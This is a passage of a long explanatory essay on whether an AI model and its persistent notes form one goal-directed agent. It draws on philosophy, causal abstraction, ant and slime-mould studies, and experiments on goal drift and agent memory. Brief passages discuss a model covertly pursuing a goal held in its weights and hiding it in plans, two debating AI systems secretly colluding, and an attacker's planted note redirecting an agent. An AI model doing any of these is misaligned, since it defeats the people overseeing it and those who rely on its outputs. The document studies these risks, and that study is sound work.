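A goal in the weights, by contrast, would survive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a worrying case where an advanced model develops its own goals and slips them into its plans for, say, a Valentine's Day party. They think this would be very hard to do secretly. Because the weights don't change while the agent runs, the model could follow a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

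That argument applies better to plans than to goals. A goal in the model's weights doesn't have to be written down, because every session starts with it, and each session could look for a new way to advance it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also assumed that nobody tells the model that its outputs are driving an agent. That assumption doesn't hold for Claude Code, where the model itself decides what to save for future sessions. And people may not notice a plan in a large repository, even if they could read it.

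So the best answer depends on the system. When the weights bias the model towards A, the goal belongs to the model, and the notes help it pursue that goal. When the weights don't bias it towards either goal, the model and its notes together are a better candidate than either part, because neither can pursue a lasting goal alone. Perrier and Bennett's doubts apply most strongly to a model that follows its notes only slightly more often than chance.

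### Does the answer depend on the boundary?

That conclusion depends on dividing the system into a model and a record, but an analyst could divide it differently. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency always requires choices of this kind. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a further choice, and they call the set of choices a *reference frame*.

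The boundary of an agent can depend on what it is doing. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick could be part of what acts and perceives or simply an object in the hand, depending on the person's activity. The source of an action depends on which causes the analyst includes. If sessions work on speed because an engineer left a note telling them to, a causal diagram that omits the engineer may show the agent as the source, and adding the engineer may change that result.

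Attributing a goal to a system involves a choice, because we can fit some goal to any behaviour, including the falling stone's. Whether the system adapts also depends on which changes we count. A policy that responds differently to different notes adapts in the sense that its behaviour changes, but the rule it follows is fixed, so the same note always produces the same response.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and don't prove it formally. They call the choices arbitrary but also suggest that usefulness might be a principle for choosing between frames, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. If some frames predict a system much better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary for someone who wants to predict it.

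Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that moving the boundary between agent and environment can change some standard measures of how well a program is doing without changing how the program runs. For example, programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network, and we can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player.

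Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations and one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. A learner predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. If the analyst treats the situations as distinct, the prediction is wrong every time. If a processing step merges them before they reach the agent, and the analyst counts that step as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. The learner receives 0.5 on average either way. A standard theorem guarantees at least that average when the situations are merged, but only −0.5 when they are kept apart, which is uninformative because the reward is never below 0.

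Moving the boundary between the agent and its environment can change the value of being in a given situation and which policy is best. It does not change the average reward that a fixed policy earns from the start, because anyone can measure that by running the policy many times and taking the average.

Searching a memory store is a processing step, like shrinking an image. Suppose a search misses the rule about legal review from the earlier example, and the agent sends the update. If we count the search as part of the environment, the model may have made the best possible choice given what it saw, but if we count it as part of the agent, the agent had the rule and failed to use it. The same number of updates go out without a review either way.

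In the ten-session example, the share of sessions spent on A is stable in this sense, and so is the change in that share after someone edits the note. Claims about goals are better supported by such numbers than by judgments about what was best for "the agent" to do.

### Higher-level agents that predict interventions

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, accept that people can describe the same system at several levels. But they treat a group as a single agent only if doing so correctly predicts what happens when someone changes its parts.

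Their method uses *causal abstraction*, which compares a detailed model of a system with a simpler one. One translation, τ, turns the values of the detailed variables *V* into values of the simpler variables *V*\*. Another, ω, turns each intervention *y* on the parts into an intervention on the simpler model. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention that ω covers,

P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P(*V*\* after ω(*y*)).

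This means we get the same probabilities whether we change the parts and then summarise the result, or summarise the change and apply it to the single agent. In a *strong* abstraction, every change to the simpler model also corresponds to some change we could make to the parts.

The simpler model contains an agent if one of its variables always responds in the best way for some utility function. Any variable would pass this test if the utility function gave every outcome the same value, so Jørgensen and colleagues also define a *non-trivial* agent, whose rule for choosing must differ between at least two settings of the rest of the system.

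Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the actor and critic that Kenton and colleagues discussed. Suppose one action leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3, and only the good state gives a reward. The critic estimates the two actions at 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor takes the first. Then an experimenter swaps the probabilities. The critic revises its estimates, and the actor takes the second action. A single agent pursuing the reward would have made the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for any probabilities of the states and rewards. This gives an argument for describing the actor and critic together, which Kenton and colleagues had not provided.

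However, the single-agent model has no variable for the critic, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone froze the critic's estimates. A similar gap would be serious for an AI model and its notes, because editing the notes is the intervention that interests us most. A single-agent model of the two would need a variable for the goal, and changing "A" to "B" in the file would have to correspond to a change in that variable.

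### Ruling agents out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups of parts cannot form a higher-level agent. The theorem concerns parts whose rules stay the same however the rules governing everything else change. If the higher-level description keeps all the information these parts act on, no strong abstraction can make them into a non-trivial agent. This is because the parts respond to the same inputs in the same way in every setting, so the group does too.

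The policy of a deployed model is a fixed rule of this kind. If the analyst counts the note among its inputs, the policy responds to a given note in the same way however the world has changed, so by the theorem it is not a non-trivial agent. If the analyst instead treats the note as part of the system and lists only the task and the code as inputs, this higher-level description omits some of the information the policy acts on, and the theorem no longer applies. Because notes let the pair adapt from one session to the next, the pair could be an agent under this description even though the frozen policy isn't.

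Having the same goal doesn't make two agents into one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model leaves out this second stable outcome, so it isn't a valid abstraction.

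Two AI sessions that read the same note could still get stuck if each maintains half of a program that runs fastest when both halves use a new library but breaks when only one does. Both sessions are trying to make the program faster, but each sensibly keeps the old library because the other still uses it. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the two agents would count as one if each chose on the correct assumption that the other would adapt to its choice. A note with the instruction "switch both halves on Monday" might achieve the same thing, but the goal "make the program faster" might not be enough.

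### When does a country act as one agent?

To show that collective agency can be a matter of degree, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers lowered some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then asked whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form.

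A neural network learned from 1,000 such interventions to predict how changes in the citizens would change each country's utility function, and the researchers tested it on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted that pollution would stay at its level before the intervention or, when the voting rule was random, that it would be at its average level.

| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
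|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit for its citizens. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the researchers assumed for countries, so the single-agent model is correct by construction. The 95% result is mainly evidence that the network learned the translation well. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it.

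Under the third rule, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, and that citizen's preferences decide. Some of the error comes from the lottery, which no model could predict. But the lottery also makes it unhelpful to say that the country wants anything in particular.

A policy that picks A or B afresh in each session is like a country that chooses a new dictator at random every day. Adding a note that nobody changes is like choosing a dictator at random once and keeping that person in office. The second country would be easy to predict, because a single citizen's preferences also have the assumed form. It would act as one agent without representing its citizens' wishes, just as a series of sessions can pursue A only because the first session happened to pick it.

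In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to groups of language-model agents that communicate directly, use a shared memory or coordinate through a shared environment. They are also interested in showing that a group is not one agent. This matters for a safety method called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. Debate fails if the two systems are secretly working towards the same end.

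They report no experiments with language models. Their method describes a system that has settled into a stable pattern, and it doesn't naturally cover how the system gets there. It therefore fits a stored note that stays the same well enough, but is harder to apply to one that every session rewrites.

Someone using the method still has to choose the variables, the interventions that matter and what counts as rational behaviour. The two agents in the earlier example counted as one under a different idea of rationality. But once those choices are fixed, a claim about a higher-level agent can turn out to be wrong, as it did for the random dictators.

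### How far can the boundary grow?

If a notes file can be part of the system, someone might ask why the engineer, the company, the power grid and the internet are not. Rupert raised the same problem about Otto and directory assistance.

The definition of a non-trivial agent limits how much the agent can include. The agent must choose by a different rule when something else in the system changes. If the agent's boundary contains everything, nothing else is left to change, so the whole world can't be a non-trivial agent.

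Below that limit, we can stop enlarging the system when adding more to it doesn't improve our predictions. Suppose the engineer who wrote the note leaves the company and later sessions carry on with A. We can then predict the sessions from the model and its record, without including the engineer. But if the engineer reads the results every morning and sends the sessions back to A whenever they stray, the engineer belongs in the system, because a description without the engineer would wrongly predict that the sessions will keep to A while the engineer is on holiday.

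The power grid fails this test, even though no session could run without it, because a power cut stops the work whatever goal is written in the note. Editing the note changes which work the sessions do. The case for counting a part as inside the system is therefore stronger if it helps determine the goal than if it only keeps the system running.

The correct boundary still depends on what we want to predict or do. To predict one session, we may need only the model and the notes it reads. To predict whether a program written by ten agents will get faster, we may need all ten and their shared store. Zhao and Zhao draw the boundary around what an owner can check, move and restore, which suits someone who has to transfer an agent to another computer. But a false note that an attacker put in the store can redirect the agent even if the owner doesn't know about it, so anyone predicting what the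 agent will do has to include it.

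## Do animal colonies and human groups become consistent when their members are not?

Some groups choose more consistently than their members, and others less so. A group can gain consistency by averaging over many members, by leaving traces in its surroundings, or by following a procedure that rules out contradictions. An AI agent's notes are traces, but they involve no averaging and often no such procedure.

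### Ants choosing a nest

*Temnothorax* ants live in small cavities, and a colony that loses its nest has to agree on a new one. Scouts inspect possible sites and lead nestmates to the ones they like. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, they start carrying the rest of the colony there. Experimenters can separate one ant from its colony and let it choose a nest alone.

In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) used ants' choice of nests to study the *decoy effect*, in which an unattractive extra option changes a chooser's preference between two others. Suppose ants like dark nests with narrow entrances, and nest A is darker while nest B has the narrower entrance. An experimenter adds a decoy, a third nest that resembles B but is even brighter inside. B is clearly better than the decoy, whereas A is darker than the decoy but has a wider entrance,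 so B may now seem the best choice. A consistent chooser who preferred A would still prefer it, because the decoy changes nothing about A or B.

Single ants switched their preference after visiting a decoy, but whole colonies facing the same choice did not. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an earlier test in which 26 colonies split about equally between two nests, and decoys had no effect on them either. This was a demanding test because, with the colonies so evenly split, a slight pull towards one nest could have changed the result.

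Averaging doesn't explain the result, because it reduces random errors but magnifies shared ones, and the colonies avoided an error that single ants tended to share. If nine ants each independently pick the better nest 80% of the time, a majority will pick it 98% of the time. But if a decoy misleads them all in the same way, so that each picks the better nest only 20% of the time, a majority will pick it only 2% of the time.

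A more likely explanation is that the ants in a colony divide up the work. According to *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018), a scout in a colony usually knows only one candidate nest, so it doesn't make the comparison that a decoy distorts. A lone ant has to visit the nests and compare them. Sasaki and colleagues found that single ants took longer to choose between two nests than to accept the only one available, as we would expect if comparing takes time. Colonies were faster with two nests than with one, as we would expect if a colony chooses whichever nest first attracts enough ants.

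With just two nests, though, the colonies in that experiment were no more accurate than the single ants, choosing the poor nest in about 18% of trials compared with about 16% for single ants. Colonies do better than single ants when there are more nests to compare. Given four good nests and four poor ones, single ants chose a poor one nearly half the time and colonies seldom did, according to *Ants are just as clever (and stupid) as people* (2014).

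Unlike these scouts, an AI session that reads notes from an earlier session follows what that session decided instead of making its own judgment. A developer could instead run nine sessions separately and take a majority vote. If the policy picked goal A in 80% of sessions, the vote would favour A 98% of the time. But voting can only strengthen a tendency that the weights already contain, so if the policy picked A and B equally often, the result would be a coin toss.

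Copies of one model also lack a kind of variety that can help a group. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) shows how members that can only answer yes or no can still find the best option if their standards differ. Suppose their standards are spread evenly from 0 to 10. An option of quality 6 satisfies 60% of them and an option of quality 7 satisfies 70%, so the better option gets more votes although no member has compared the two. If every member had a standard of 5, both options would get every vote. Sessions of the same model differ through random sampling and what they read, but they share the same weights.

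### When the colony does worse

Colonies lose their advantage over single ants when the choice is easy. Yirka (2013) describes experiments in which colonies did better than single ants when two nests were close in quality, but chose less accurately when one nest was much better. Sasaki (2013), in *Psychology of a superorganism*, attributes colonies' mistakes to *positive feedback*, in which the more ants a site has, the more it attracts. This helps a colony act on a small difference, but can also commit it to a poor nest that attracted more ants early on.

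Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, modelled how a group chooses between options. In their model, commitment to an option grows faster the more commitment it already has relative to its rivals, and decays at a constant rate. In one case with three options, only 36% of members chose the best one, while 32% chose each of the others. With stronger feedback, 96% could end up at the best option, but the group could also settle on a worse one, depending on where commitment first built up.

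The strength of feedback that works best depends on the number of options. Adding an option can therefore change what a group prefers even if its members follow the same rules. Nicolis and colleagues suggest this is why slime moulds, which have strong feedback, change their preferences between foods when offered additional foods, while the ants, whose feedback is weaker, can remain stable.

When most later sessions follow a note, that is also strong positive feedback, so agreement in the ten-session example is not evidence that each session judged the goal worthwhile.

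### Traces left in the surroundings

*Stigmergy* is coordination through traces left in the surroundings. An ant that finds food lays a chemical trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, so they can coordinate without meeting the ant that found the food or remembering the route. Traces can also keep animals away from a place. Honeybees mark flowers they have emptied, as The Conversation explains, and foxes mark places where they have dug up stored food.

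*Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) tested whether such a trace can serve as memory for an organism without a brain. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that creeps towards food and leaves a mat of slime behind it. Given a choice between a clean path and a slimy one, with the same food at the end of each, 39 of 40 slime moulds took the clean path. When both paths were slimy, they took either one.

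The main experiment put a U-shaped barrier between the slime mould and some sugar. The sugar spreads through the jelly the slime mould moves on and draws the slime mould into the U. To get out, it has to move away from the sugar for a while, which it won't do if it only heads for where the sugar is strongest. If it avoids places it has already been, it eventually finds its way around the barrier.

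When slime moulds had to get around a barrier to reach sugar, 23 of 24 on clean jelly reached it within 120 hours. Only 8 of 24 reached it on jelly already coated in slime, which masked their own trails, and this group spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already crossed. Without the barrier, the coating made no significant difference to how fast the slime moulds reached the sugar, so it probably didn't weaken them or hide the sugar from them.

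This experiment tests an external memory by interfering with it. The coating left the trail in place but made it useless, because a mark that is everywhere can't show where the slime mould has been. Similarly, an AI agent's memory store could be intact but useless if every entry were labelled "important". The coating came from other slime moulds of the same laboratory stock, so a slime mould also reacts to marks it didn't make, much as an agent may act on whatever it finds in a shared store.

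*Slime Mould, Extended Mind and Stigmergy* (2012) connects the experiment with the philosophical debate about Otto's notebook. But the trail records only where the slime mould has been, and the sugar attracts the mould with or without a readable trail. The experiment therefore shows that a trace can help an organism reach a goal, not that it can give the organism one. An ant trail comes a little closer to setting a goal. All the ants want food, but the trail can determine which of several sources the colony uses.

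Trail-following can leave an ant colony stuck with a worse food source. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, note that in earlier laboratory experiments colonies often failed to move their foragers when a better source became available. In their own experiments with the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, crowding at the food counteracted the effect of the trail and kept the colony able to switch sources. Crowding doesn't limit the use of a text file, because any number of sessions can follow the same note without getting in one another's way. The note also doesn't fade unless someone gives it an expiry date.

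### Votes that contradict one another

A human group can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines a political party that votes in March on whether to raise taxes, in June on whether to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. The questions are linked because, if the party won't borrow, it can't increase both kinds of spending without raising taxes.

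| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No, spend less |
| Member B | No | No, spend less | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose each member of a party has a budget that adds up, but the budget chosen by majority vote doesn't. Majority voting has then made the party less consistent than any of its members. Pettit calls this problem the *discursive dilemma*.

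A better method of counting votes won't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can do all of the following: accept every combination of consistent individual views, give each member equal weight, decide every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always reach a complete and consistent set of judgments.

Pettit proposes that the group check each new question against the judgments it has already recorded. The party has ruled out higher taxes and promised more for defence, so in September it would have to refuse other spending, although two of its three members want it. It could occasionally revoke an earlier decision instead, but if it did so every time, nobody could rely on its commitments.

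The record makes the party consistent, but the same three people with the same opinions could produce three different budgets, depending on the order of the votes. If the two spending votes had come first, both would have passed and the party would have had to raise taxes. If the votes on taxes and other spending had come first, it would have had to cut defence.

Pettit argues that a group that reasons this way is an agent in its own right, because it can reach a judgment that none of its members shares. In another example, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each condition passes by two votes to one. But each worker rejects a different condition, so all three think the company should not buy the protection. If the company follows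 its votes on the conditions, it will buy the protection anyway.

This comes closer than the ants or the slime mould to a goal that belongs only to the whole. Jørgensen and colleagues' formal account would also require that treating the company as a single agent correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a worker's mind.

The workers might also foresee the result and vote to change it. If the first worker believes that the danger is serious but votes that it isn't, that condition fails and everyone keeps the pay rise. We would need to know what that worker wanted to explain the outcome, and treating the company as one agent would hide the worker's motive. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which reports an empirical test of the dilemma, concludes that the dilemma reveals something about how to design institutions, not that groups have minds. Even on that view, checking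 decisions against a record can make a group more consistent.

The same dilemma can arise in an AI agent's notes. Three sessions might each record a different requirement: a program must stay small, support every old file format, and gain a large new feature. Each decision could be reasonable, and each session could have had a workable plan, even if no program could meet all three. A model that reads the notes may detect the conflict, but an ordinary notes file doesn't require it to check. Developers could add a hook that compares each new decision with the record before the agent can save it, which would make the agent more like Pettit's party.

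### How a cockpit remembers

An airliner's cockpit combines lasting traces with a procedure for checking them. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 prepares to land. As the plane slows, the pilots have to extend panels on the wings so that the wings still produce enough lift. The minimum safe speed depends on the plane's weight and on which panels are extended. At about 122,000 pounds, it is 227 knots with all the panels retracted and 177 knots with only the front ones extended.

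About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the workload is fairly light, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a gauge, turns a booklet to the card for that weight and puts it where both pilots can see it. The pilots then slide small markers, called *speed bugs*, to the right places around the edges of their airspeed dials. Later, when they are much busier, they can change the wing setting as the needle nears a marker, without having to remember the number 177.

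The markers replace the task of remembering a number with the easier task of seeing whether a needle is close to a marker. Hutchins thinks "memory aids" is the wrong name for them because they don't improve anyone's memory. In Hutchins's view, the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, so researchers should study the crew and instruments as one system. They can also observe much of this system's memory directly by looking at the cards and markers, as someone studying an AI agent can read its notes.

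Hutchins observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, but the paper is a simplified description of the procedure, not an experiment, and doesn't compare how often crews make mistakes with and without the markers. A later critique, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, says this approach improves on studying individual pilots but argues that it still falls short of describing how the whole system works. The markers store facts, not goals, since the pilots already want to land safely.

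Before landing, each pilot checks the markers on the two dials against each other and against the card. This can reveal a marker in the wrong place. But if the first pilot turned to the wrong card, both dials may match it, and all three will be wrong. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the gauge a few inches away.

An AI agent's notes can agree for the same bad reason if later sessions copied them all from one mistaken entry. Comparing the notes wouldn't reveal the mistake. Anthropic's "dreaming" process found the false note in the video game by checking the original logs, which served the same purpose as the gauge. A note that sets a goal is harder to check. If a person chose the goal, that person can confirm it, but if an earlier session picked it at random, a reader can learn from the logs only that it did so.

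## What happens when AI agents are given lasting memory?

Researchers can copy an AI agent and change its memory without changing the model, which they can't do with a human pilot. The effect of lasting memory depends partly on how steady the model is without it.

### How steady are models on their own?

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks might lack the skill, or it might have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG don't separate these cases. They tested each skill on its own, simulated how well the model would do if it used all of them fully, and scored it as

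(actual result − random result) / (full-skill result − random result).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, but it can only measure them imprecisely. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, so two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average. If a model's measuring skill should get it to 17 cm but it only reaches 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, and most fell short of a full score on some tasks, usually because they measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. Telling the models to "really go for it" helped a little.

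The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal may be a fairly stable trait. But Everitt and colleagues measured this only for goals given in the prompt. A model could get a full score on every goal it is given without having any goal that lasts from one day to the next.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked at whether models make the same mistakes each time. They call error *bias* when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer and *variance* when its answers change from one attempt to the next. Total error is bias² + variance, and *error-incoherence* is the share that comes from variance.

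The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

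Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model that varies little can still score high. A model with an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 25%. A better model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, scores 60% although it varies less. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as coherent as smaller models or less so, a trend that Hägele and colleagues call noisy.

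They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence for the worry about coherence that Carlsmith's sceptic raised. However, the attempts in these experiments were independent, and a record removes that independence. In the ten-session example, the choice between A and B is pure variance across many projects. But once the agent records its choice in the first session, it repeats that choice in most later sessions of the same project. Someone who sees only that project would mistake a random error for a systematic one.

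### When the history outweighs the goal

*Goal drift* is easiest to study within one long run, where the conversation so far acts as the record. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. In the harder tests, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step for up to 64 trading quarters, then return to cutting emissions.

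The drift score compares the agent with one that faced no such distraction. If the undistracted agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies and the tested agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell old holdings. In general, agents were worse at undoing earlier investments than at choosing new ones.

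Arike and colleagues then altered the history to find the cause. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replaced replies. They suspect that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier turns, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

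The researchers also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini kept to the goal better when it continued a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had started. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued GPT-4o mini's runs, it bought the wrong stocks for the first time. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, and Claude still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini whichever history both were given.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini, even under pressure from simulated news and emails. They then had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to their goal when working alone, mostly moved further from it. Models that reason at length before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across these tests.

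In one version, the agent had to go back to maximising profit after a long period of cutting emissions. Most models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. An observer who saw only the new purchases would have concluded that the models had fully switched back. The portfolio preserved a trace of the old goal, much as half-finished code does in a repository.

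Another test gave each model its own history. After the model had sought profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the system prompt to name emissions as the goal, without announcing the change in the conversation. The history led Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to consistently keep seeking profit instead of pursuing the new goal, while the version of Claude with extended reasoning usually switched.

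Models that obey system prompts more reliably do not always resist drift better. When Menon and colleagues put directly contradictory goals in the system prompt and the user's message, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than several models that resisted inherited drift better. A brief test of obedience may therefore be a poor predictor of what a model will do with a long record.

### Memory that keeps an agent on course

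Memory across sessions can help an agent keep to what a user wants. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) followed people who worked with an agent over three sessions. Compared with an agent without memory, the agent with memory needed fewer and fewer turns to reach an answer that satisfied them, and its notes about each person became more detailed. The goal came from the user, and the memory mainly saved the user from having to restate it.

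In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of a Claude Opus 4.7 agent on identical simulated islands and gave them no task. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. A file described the agent as curious and easily bored. Every hour for thirty hours, the software cleared each agent's context and reset its island, so only the agent's files carried over.

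The thirteen agents developed different habits. Agent 9 climbed to high points, tried a version of bowling, and later settled into laying out a different pattern of objects each hour. Agent 12 spent most of its time making patterns and never got onto a raised platform. It was the only agent that never recorded how to combine a jump with a movement, the technique the others used for climbing. Agent 12 might have stayed on the ground because it lacked this note, or it might never have tried to climb and so had nothing to record.

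Deleting notes gives better evidence that they affect performance. After the thirty hours, the researchers set the agents measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. Agents with experience generally did better than new ones. When the researchers deleted the entries about a technique, performance fell on the task that required it, and when they deleted a false belief, performance improved. Agent 9 had found such a mistake by itself. Its notes recorded as fact that the rock couldn't be placed on things, but it tried again and succeeded, which led it to discover that throwing the rock could produce new cubes.

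So the notes carried skills and beliefs, and perhaps habits, from hour to hour. The experimenters supplied the goals in the deletion tests, so those tests don't show that the notes carried goals. The divergence between agents suggests this more strongly, though thirty unconnected sessions would also differ by chance.

### Memory that agents ignore or misuse

An agent can do better after receiving notes without using their content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of 13 models across 9 sets of tasks, leaving the models' weights unchanged. Some memories were full logs of past successes, and others were short lessons drawn from them. The researchers shuffled the steps in the logs, swapped in logs of unrelated tasks, corrupted the lessons, or replaced the lessons with symbols such as "%$#&".

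Tampering with the logs usually hurt performance badly, while tampering with the lessons usually changed little, even in a system that stored only lessons. In that system, removing the lessons lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made almost no difference. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the mere presence of a block of advice, whatever its content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons were too vague to guide action, that models give more weight to whatever is nearest in the context, and that on some tasks the model already knew enough.

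An agent has to work out how to apply a lesson such as "check your assumptions", while an instruction such as "run the tests before you finish" specifies a particular action. This difference may explain why the result seems to conflict with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that coding agents follow instruction files well.

An agent can also have the right information in its context and act as though the information concerned someone else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes "Paul", a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automatic checks for new work, the assistant began to refer to Paul as another entity. The conversation history was intact, but the software had included the description of Paul in the system prompt only when the session started and omitted it each time the session resumed.

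When Fraile Navarro recreated this fault, the agent showed at least one sign of failure in 37 of 40 sessions. When the description was restored on every turn, it didn't fail in any of 20 sessions. A single automatic check was enough for the agent to fail, and more checks didn't make failure more likely. But if the user had just had a rich conversation with Paul, the agent remained Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the description.

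The change was also easy to miss. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", some agents that had gone back to normal conversation answered as Claude. On one way of coding the answers, only 1 of 18 such agents still identified as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 whose description had stayed in place. An agent that calls itself Claude might still do Paul's work, so this is evidence about identity and not directly about goals. It is another case of an agent not following a record it has in front of it.

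Stronger models may benefit less from memory, or even perform worse with it. *REM* (2026) tested five coding models with access to experience from past runs. The memories helped models of middling ability but lowered the success rate of the strongest by several percentage points. Each condition was run only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that reminders helped a stronger model less.

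Old notes become harmful when the world changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks they completed only 3–10% of the time without earlier experience. Valid experience made the tasks possible, but much of the gain disappeared when the tool they had to use had since changed. Agents had recorded the old way of using the tool in 60–73% of their memory files. Even with outdated experience, they could still identify what to produce. Their first attempt had the right content, such as the right participants, in 95–100% of runs, and their mistakes were in how they entered it.

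That is a milder failure than losing the goal, because the agent can correct it using an error message or the tool's documentation. Agents with notes searched the documentation in 24–34% of cases, compared with 2% for agents that relied on the earlier conversation.

### Copies of copies

Many memory systems save space by repeatedly summarising what they hold. This can gradually distort the content, a problem that Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call *semantic drift* in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. Their paper proposes safeguards but does not measure the problem. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, because a mistake in one summary also affects what the system retrieves when it writes the next. If the system keeps the original text and can go back to it, errors should stay roughly level.

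Suppose each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a statement of the goal intact. After twenty summaries, each made from the last, the chance that the statement survives is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the system instead makes every summary from the original, the latest one still has a 95% chance of containing the goal.

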